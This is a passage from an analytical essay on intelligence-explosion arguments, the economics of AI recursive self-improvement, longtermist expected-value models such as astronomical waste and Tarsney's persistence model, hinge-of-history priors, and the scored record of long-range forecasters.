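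Sutton would do better to argue that it would be good for machines to succeed us, rather than that it is inevitable. We don't usually think it a tragedy that our children outlive us, change our customs and eventually run the world. If a machine could have a life as rich as ours, it is hard to see why it should matter that it is made of silicon, and a universe full of such lives might be far better than an empty one. I think this is a serious argument, but it depends on the machines being conscious, on their lives going well and on what happens to the people already here. Jezos says that unconscious forms of intelligence will be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but he gives no evidence for this, and bacteria have done very well for billions of years without any sign of consciousness.

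### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that superintelligence is coming does not depend on a cosmic trend. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

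The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as we are.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which he describes as being as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

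Each step depends on nothing preventing it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. The step from the second stage to superintelligence also relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent better at this than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as good as the first. Chalmers supports the thesis by noting that small differences in intelligence between people can make a large difference to what they design, as with Turing and an average person. But this compares designers who faced the same problems, so it doesn't show how much harder the problems become after the easy ones are solved.

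The philosopher David Thorstad presses this weakness in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He does not say that machines can never surpass us, but he thinks the growth that Good and Chalmers expect is scientifically implausible. He argues that so extraordinary a claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied, and he gives several reasons to doubt it:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
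- **Bottlenecks.** Progress can stop at whichever part of the work improves most slowly.
- **Physical limits.** Machines need energy, materials and money.
- **Poor returns on computing power.** In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce steady improvements in performance.

The last objection depends on how one measures performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If a program gains the same number of points with each doubling of computing power, its progress is steady when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds. To find out whether machines could speed up their own development, we need to know how much more research a better machine can do.

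### The condition for speeding up

Suppose that each time the ability of AI doubles, it can do three times as much research in a given period, but the next doubling requires twice as much research. Each doubling then takes two-thirds as long as the last. If the first took a year, all the rest would, in theory, fit into the following two years. If research only doubles while the difficulty triples, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows even though the machines keep improving. Growth speeds up only if the amount of research AI can do rises by a larger factor than the amount needed for the next doubling.

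In Thorstad's chip example, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling needed only about a sixth more researchers than the last. If each doubling had raised the amount of research by more than a sixth, chips would have improved faster and faster. Ideas did become harder to find, but slowly enough that a feedback loop could have kept up.

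Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the condition into something we can measure. They ask when AI would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. Their condition is

return to research × extra research per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

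The return to research is how fast algorithms become more efficient, divided by how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so the condition holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

### The evidence in 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers who answered a survey said that AI now made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help in February 2025, the reported gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would require a roughly tenfold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although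 it seems to be getting stronger.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because experiments still take time and computing power.

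However, the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One study that Cunningham and colleagues review puts the improvement in efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate would pass but the 4 per cent estimate still would not. I therefore think "not yet" is the more likely answer, but I give little weight to the exact gap.

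Consistent with this, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Two companies that sell AI have also reported signs that it is becoming more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for its models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds such work worth paying for, but the figure measures use rather than results, and we don't know how small the share was to begin with.

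Even if the condition is met one day, it may not stay met. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may speed up first in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without becoming much better at everything else. Such a system could improve its own code very quickly and still fall well short of superintelligence.

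### What an intelligence explosion would imply about the cosmos

This evidence barely supports the claim that the universe tends towards intelligence. Someone who thinks the human mind was a fluke could expect the same results from AI companies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Whether superintelligence arrives in three years or three centuries would also make little difference to a trend that works over billions of years.

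Strong evidence for an intelligence explosion could count against the trend. If any species with computers soon produced superintelligence, and superintelligence usually spread into space in search of energy, as Schmidhuber expects, such species would be easy to notice because each would soon transform its surroundings. Astronomers have found no sign of this. So the easier an intelligence explosion is, the rarer species like ours must be, unless something keeps the machines at home or makes them very hard to see.

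## The argument from the size of the future

A vast future for intelligence might be possible even if nothing in the universe tends towards one. Some philosophers think this possibility alone should decide what we do now. They argue that if the future could hold enough good lives, a tiny change in the chance of reaching it matters more than anything else we could achieve. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Their argument doesn't require intelligence to last forever, so Krauss and Starkman's limit on the number of thoughts in an accelerating universe hardly affects it.

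### What a century of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous. Stars are burning their fuel while nobody uses the energy, and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that energy could have supported. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10^13 stars.

| How people would use the energy | Lives lost per century of delay |
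|---|---|
| They harness everything that now goes to waste | at least 10^46 |
| They run simulated human minds on computers around each star | 10^38 |
| Ten billion biological humans live around each star | 10^23 |

The first figure comes from Ćirković, and Bostrom distrusts it because no known technology could use energy so completely. He gets the second by dividing the 10^42 operations per second that one star could supply by the 10^17 that he thinks a human brain needs. Even by the third figure, each second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

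The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10^23. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter, and for his main conclusion he is right. Suppose a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years. Arriving 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of that, and so would adding one percentage point to the chance of never arriving. The number of lives appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Nobody today can delay the future by anything like 10 million years, so Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care about safety far more than speed. Their chief goal should be to reduce existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss if we never expand at all, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*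 points out.)

The number of lives matters when we compare reducing existential risk with curing disease today. That comparison also depends on premises about value: that creating happy people is good, that creating twice as many is about twice as good, and that a life counts as much in a million years as it does now. Bostrom considers someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of those people will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a terrible loss, but he thinks it is comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

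### From Mercury to four billion galaxies

Bostrom assumes that a civilization could reach the stars he counts. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, try to show that it could reach other galaxies too. They use exploratory engineering, which means showing by calculation that a technology is allowed by known physics, without claiming that anybody will build it. To narrow down what people could plausibly build, they make two assumptions: that humans can eventually reproduce anything nature does, and that they can automate any task. The plan is as follows:

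1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space.
2. Other machines turn the material into more solar collectors, which takes about five years. The new collectors supply more power for mining, so the work speeds up. After 31 years Mercury is gone, most of it in the last four.
3. The collectors now surround the Sun and turn a third of its output into useful power.
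4. Factories build replicators, machines that can copy themselves from the material in an asteroid. Each weighs 30 grams and travels with a rocket for slowing down.
5. Electromagnetic guns fire these probes straight at every galaxy within reach.
6. Each replicator that arrives builds its own collectors and sends probes to the stars around it.

The rocket has to carry its own fuel, so its type determines how fast the probe can travel and still stop:

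| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of the design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. A rocket's starting mass rises exponentially as its efficiency falls. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as they assume, their equation would give a launch mass of roughly 9,500 tonnes instead of about 31 (which they round up to 35). Powering the launches would then take less than a week instead of half an hour, which is still a short time for a civilization that can dismantle a planet.

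Dust is a more serious problem for the fastest probes. The paper proposes sending 40 antimatter probes to each galaxy, because a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy one at that speed. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to hundreds of trillions. The paper describes reaching beyond our local group of galaxies as problematic in that case. By its formula, however, extra dust would affect the slower probes much less. Fewer than two are needed per galaxy now, and at most about a thousand would be needed with ten times as much dust.

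Most of the result therefore depends on the replicator. Without machines that build machines, the panels never cover more than the first square kilometre, and a probe can't do anything when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. This is good evidence that small self-copying things can exist, but weaker evidence that one could mine an asteroid after a journey of perhaps billions of years. The replicator's size is less important, because even with a 500-tonne replicator, like one in a detailed 1980 design, powering the launches would take between about 900 and 11,000 years.

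### "Physics allows it" and "it will happen"

If these calculations are right, they refute the claim that intergalactic travel would take impossible amounts of energy, but they don't show how likely such travel is. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, for example, though it has been physically possible the whole time.

Armstrong and Sandberg think some civilisation would probably try to colonise in this way, though they don't claim it will happen. As energy becomes more abundant, a small group could carry out the project, whether it wanted to spread happiness, practise its religion or escape its government. A government might send probes first to stop such groups from escaping.

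This is a good argument about motives, but it also makes it harder to explain why we see no other civilizations. They calculate that a civilization in any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if it had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. If none has come because something usually stops civilizations before they expand, the same thing might stop us, which would greatly reduce the expected size of our future.

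### How long an effect has to last

A large future matters to our choices only if we can affect it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it declines.

Suppose that we do something that makes the world better by an amount v every year, and that each year there is a small chance r that some event wipes out the effect. The chance that it has survived for t years is about e^(-rt), so its total expected value is

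∫ v e^(-rt) dt = v/r

where the integral runs over all future time. If r is 1 in 1,000, the effect lasts for 1,000 years on average and is worth 1,000 times v. Halving r doubles the total.

If people spread through space at a steady speed, the region they occupy is a growing sphere, and its volume rises as the cube of time. Saving such a civilization is therefore worth about ct^3 per year after t years, where c is a constant, and the total becomes

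∫ c t^3 e^(-rt) dt = 6c/r^4

Now halving r multiplies the total by sixteen, and cutting r to a tenth multiplies the total by ten thousand. An effect that lasts longer also continues into a time when there is far more to affect.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme that saves about 333 lives with spending it on research to prevent human extinction, perhaps in a pandemic. He deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to the research. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on preventing extinction for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. He counts only benefits more than a thousand years away, and assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million people live around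 each star.

Two kinds of event can wipe out the benefit. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that the money saved. Or a new intelligent species could have taken our place anyway, in which case our extinction would have made less difference. The table shows the value of the research, counting the health programme as 1:

| Chance per year that the effect is wiped out | If humans settle space | If they stay on Earth |
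|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the value of settling space rises by a factor of ten thousand, as the formula predicts. It then rises more slowly because the settlers have filled the Milky Way and find fewer stars beyond it. If humans settle space, the research overtakes the health programme when r falls below about 1 in 7,400 per year, but if they don't, r has to fall below about 1 in 83 million. So on these cautious figures, much of the case for longtermism depends on humans settling space.

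Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that we should not pick a single value. Suppose we think there is one chance in a thousand that humans will settle space and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. Even if every other assumption stays pessimistic, the research is worth 47 times as much as the health programme, because small chances of an enormous future account for most of its expected value.

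This worries Tarsney, because he estimates that the advantage of the research could depend on assumptions with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less. Someone who follows the calculation would let 333 people die for that chance. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities fanaticism, and they have not agreed on how to avoid it without creating other problems. Tarsney adds that more generous assumptions about what money can achieve would make the probabilities much less extreme.

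He concludes that the case for longtermism probably holds, though perhaps over thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With r at 1 in 100,000, nearly all the expected value comes within the next two million years. Preventing extinction also does better in the model than reforming institutions, because later generations can undo a reform or make it themselves.

### If the danger never passes

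David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction less valuable, whereas the people who worry most about extinction often assume that preventing it is most valuable when the risk is high. Harris, summarising Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, presents it as a challenge to the claim that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of our resources.

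The reasoning begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value and carries the same risk. If that risk is 20 per cent and we survive this century, we can expect 1/0.2 = 5 centuries of value, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds a 2 per cent chance of getting those 5 centuries, which is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk in every century were 1 per cent instead, survival would be worth 100 centuries, but reducing this century's risk by a tenth would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, because the same dangers would return in the next.

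Bostrom's percentage point was a change in the chance that humanity *ever* settles space, which is far harder to achieve than the same change in one century's risk. According to a summary of another paper by Thorstad, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, leading models overstate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude, and the first mistake is confusion about cumulative risk. To have even a one in a million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below about 1 in 700,000 per century.

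The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high now because we have not yet learned to control dangerous technology, but it will soon fall and stay low. Suppose it falls from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent after this century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of one. This gain depends on the risk falling soon. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain drops to about 27 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the gain is little more than a tenth of a century, because we would almost certainly not survive that long.

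Settling other planets would reduce the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Tarsney argues that these dangers are probably small compared with engineered diseases and artificial superintelligence, against which distance may offer little protection. He also points out that most of today's greatest worries were unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may keep bringing new dangers. Thorstad thinks that arguments for a steep fall in risk are too weak unless they appeal to AI. A superintelligence that people had learned to control might well prevent other disasters, but then the argument from the size of the future depends on a forecast about AI.

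A defender needs to give the time of perils only a modest probability. At 1 per cent, the expected gain in the example is still about two centuries, twenty times the gain under permanent risk. This is a strong reply, and it doesn't require minuscule probabilities. Thorstad's objection still matters because it shows that the argument depends on a particular claim about future risk that people can investigate. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model with changing risks and different patterns of growth to find out when reducing risk should be a global priority.

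### Is this century special?

All these calculations need probabilities, and people disagree enormously about them. Tarsney mentions a reviewer who might give some of his favourable assumptions a probability as low as 10^-1000. With a probability that low, no future that physics allows would be large enough to matter.

One reason to choose a very low prior is that the claim would make us suspiciously important. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live at the hinge of history. MacAskill (2019) observes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that longtermists tend to agree. He thinks they generally put the probability that this is the most influential century ever above 10 per cent, and that many would put it above 30.

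*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022) gives two arguments against this. First, only one century can be the most influential, so if civilization lasts for a million centuries, we should give ours about one chance in a million before looking at the evidence. MacAskill thinks the evidence is too weak to overcome this. Second, our ability to influence events has grown over time, so we should expect later generations to have more of it. Someone who accepts this might invest money for them to spend.

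The second argument extrapolates a trend, which would end if some event permanently determined the future. Extinction, for example, would end a species' influence no matter how much it had learned.

Toby Ord, who had worked with Sandberg on the Fermi paradox, attacked the prior in a comment on the 2019 post. He argued that we know our century is near the beginning of history, so we should not treat it as one picked at random from the whole. Some decisive events can happen only once, and the first opportunities for them come in early centuries. Ord preferred a prior modelled on Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). This prior depends on how many centuries have passed, not on how many are to come.

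Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and says that his definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways. The definition could matter because an extra million dollars might do the most good in a century when hardly anyone is working on a problem, while the events that determine the future happen in another.

Treating ourselves as a random sample also favours a short future over a vast one, which longtermists may not want. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* explains this reasoning, known as the doomsday argument and devised by Brandon Carter. Suppose you are roughly the sixty billionth human. If 100 billion people will ever live, a random person has a 1 in 100 billion chance of having exactly your place in the order of births. If 10^18 will live, the chance is ten million times smaller, so your place favours the shorter future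 by that factor. Anyone who uses random sampling to show that our century is ordinary has to explain why the same method doesn't show that the vast future is very unlikely. The Self-Indication Assumption cancels the effect, but it brings the problems described at the start.

### A penalty for importance

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a more severe rule in his 2013 essay *Pascal's Muggle*. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to save an unimaginably large number of people. If the number is large enough, a simple expected-value calculation favors paying. Robin Hanson had suggested a way to avoid this conclusion. If N people exist, at most one of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the prior for being that person should be no more than about 1/N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty.

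The penalty grows as fast as the stakes, so the stranger can't win just by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky was uneasy about it because the penalty can become so large that no evidence a human could receive would overcome it. You would have to go on disbelieving the stranger even after watching him tear open the sky. The problem is less severe for futures of the size Bostrom considers. If the penalty is 10^-23, correctly predicting 77 coin tosses in a row would be enough evidence to overcome it.

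Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2021 essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that both sides bear a burden of proof, because every alternative is strange too. If people will spread through the galaxy, but not for 100,000 years, we are still living in the first hundred-thousandth of a period that could last ten billion years. Anyone who thinks people will never spread has to explain what will stop every later generation.

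Karnofsky is right that we can't reject a view simply because it makes our time unusual. But his argument supports the claim that we are early much better than the claim that this century is decisive, because all thousand centuries in those 100,000 years would be early.

### The same evidence with four priors

Suppose we collect all the evidence that this century will decide humanity's future, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and rapid progress in AI. To be generous, suppose it is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The conclusion then depends on the prior:

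| Source of the prior | Probability before the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| One century picked from a million | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 3,002 | 25% |
| Laplace's rule, counting 110 centuries of farming | 1 in 112 | 90% |
| Leverage penalty with 10^23 lives at stake | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 10^20 |

Someone who uses the first prior ends up with a probability far below the 10 per cent that MacAskill treats as significant, and might save money for a more important century. The second and third priors lead to probabilities above 10 per cent, which might persuade someone to spend everything now. Laplace's rule doesn't settle the question either, because the result changes from 25 to 90 per cent depending on when we start counting.

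The last row affects the argument most. Multiplying 10^23 lives by a probability of 1 in 10^20 gives 1,000 lives. With 10^38 lives at stake, the penalty would grow in proportion and the answer would still be 1,000. If we accept the leverage penalty, the size of the future no longer matters, and the argument depends entirely on the strength of the evidence. A longtermist can fairly object that much of our apparent influence comes from living early, which we can confirm by looking around. But influence also requires early choices to last, and we can't observe that yet.

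MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some events this century could have effects that last indefinitely, for example if AI systems enforce an institution's rules forever. That would make Tarsney's r very small. But AI systems could enforce the rules of bad institutions too, so this possibility makes the choice of institutions more important without showing that the outcome will be good.

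Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of this dispute. In *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett, they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Reducing the chance of human extinction in the next few years by a tenth of a percentage point would save, on average, about 8 million of the people alive today. It is uncertain whether a particular programme could achieve that, but we can compare it with other ways of saving lives without estimating how many people will live in the far future.

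## How well long-range forecasts have done

Much of the argument about the far future depends on forecasts for the next few decades, such as whether the risk of extinction will fall or whether AI will speed up research. People have long made forecasts ten or more years ahead, and enough of these can now be checked to give some idea of how often they are right.

### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

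In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on them when making grants. He found it hard to learn much, because most of the forecasts had defects that later research could not fix.

The most common defect was vagueness. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was specific enough to check, and it was about 3 per cent too high.

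Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but people disagree about where a city ends, and the two sources researchers found had no figures for 2000.

Few forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if she gave each forecast a 90 per cent chance, but not if she gave each 50 per cent. A 2002 paper judged that about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the best-known works of professional futurism, were accurate. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90 to 95 per cent sure, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), draws a more favourable conclusion from the same figure. He thinks people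 often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they present them as near certainties.

A good score also means little without a baseline. A forecaster can be right every time by making only easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To detect skill, we need to compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions. Most old studies don't allow this comparison. Their forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies, or paid by the same funders, ever went back to check the forecasts.

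By these standards, von Foerster's doomsday forecast followed good practice. He gave a quantity, a date and a margin of error, so we can tell that he was wrong. Modis also gave dates for his milestones, but what counted as a milestone was up to him.

### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected them in 1988 and 1997. By 2022 he could score all the forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. The results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

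Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some specialised in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. Each group judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. They spent about a minute on each country.

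Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

(f - x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The "base rate" rows in the table show the score from forecasting, for every case, the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

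| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base rate. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to cases in which a country went nuclear and 9 per cent to the rest, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups beat the base rate by about a third over 5 and 10 years, but by only about a tenth over 25.

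The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023) suggests that the difference may arise because nuclear proliferation is a technical subject, so people who only follow the news miss important facts. A country that wants a bomb has to go through known, slow steps to get the material, but there is no comparable list of steps for a secession.

This is real evidence that some people can forecast some questions 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Tetlock and his co-authors also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as placid.

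The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

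### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

Predictions about technology are closer to the claims about AI. Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because people remember them for their fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and graded each one for accuracy and difficulty. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and omits ambiguous results.

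| Writer | Right, all predictions | Right, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov impressive, Heinlein unserious and the overall record fine. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb, which scored the predictions, usually assigned them the author's average time horizon. Only 18 of the scored predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated, and 11 of those were right.

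The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, at 10 per cent. Several others had been too vague to grade. He thinks they failed because they applied a few big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially. The people he found more accurate, including Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, knew their own industry in detail. That comparison is suggestive at best, because Luu picked the good forecasters from memory and probably remembered people who had turned out to be right.

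Kurzweil is the most useful case, because several people have graded him:

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | about as many right as wrong |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 52% flatly false; wrong ones outnumber right ones by almost 3 to 1 |
| Luu | a Wikipedia list | 7% correct |

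Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Sandberg on the plan for reaching other galaxies, split the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into separate statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. The first two rows cover the same forecasts for 2009, so most of the gap between them comes from how each grader treated partly true statements. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in the answer, so the volunteers' result deserves more weight. His accuracy seems to have fallen between the two volunteer rounds, as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty, although many of the later predictions were also bolder.

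Luu graded a list that an article had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. The list drew on several books, so his 7 per cent and Kurzweil's 86 per cent are scores for different sets of predictions. Luu also explains some of the errors. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had started with too high a rate and then assumed it would increase.

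Karnofsky and Luu graded different people, Karnofsky to learn whether casual predictions are right often enough to be worth hearing, and Luu to learn which methods to trust. Neither has a baseline for how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Being right 44 per cent of the time would show remarkable skill if informed readers in 1964 had given each prediction a 5 per cent chance, but none if they had given each a 44 per cent chance. Nobody asked those readers, so we can't say whether the record is good, only that it is far from reliable.

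### Experts can also be too cautious

Bold forecasts are sometimes right. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, suggests that educated people usually underestimate what technology will be able to do, while futurists are better at judging what is possible but often expect it too soon.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people forecast the risks facing humanity and answered many shorter-range questions. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

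The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions that could be resolved by the middle of 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

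The four results are not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The forecasters overestimated how fast some climate technologies would advance, but the tendency to underestimate AI seems to have persisted. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

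People who expect superintelligence soon can fairly cite this against anyone who relies on expert caution, but it is weaker evidence for their own predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. Test scores are much easier to define than an AI system's effects on research or the economy, and someone who underestimates future scores can still overestimate those effects.

### Why the death of the Sun is easier to date

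The difficulty of a forecast doesn't depend only on how far ahead it looks. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in about 5 billion years, but nobody can say who will govern France in 2060.

A rough calculation gives the Sun's lifetime. About a tenth of its mass will turn from hydrogen into helium before the core runs out, and this process converts 0.7 per cent of the mass involved into energy. So

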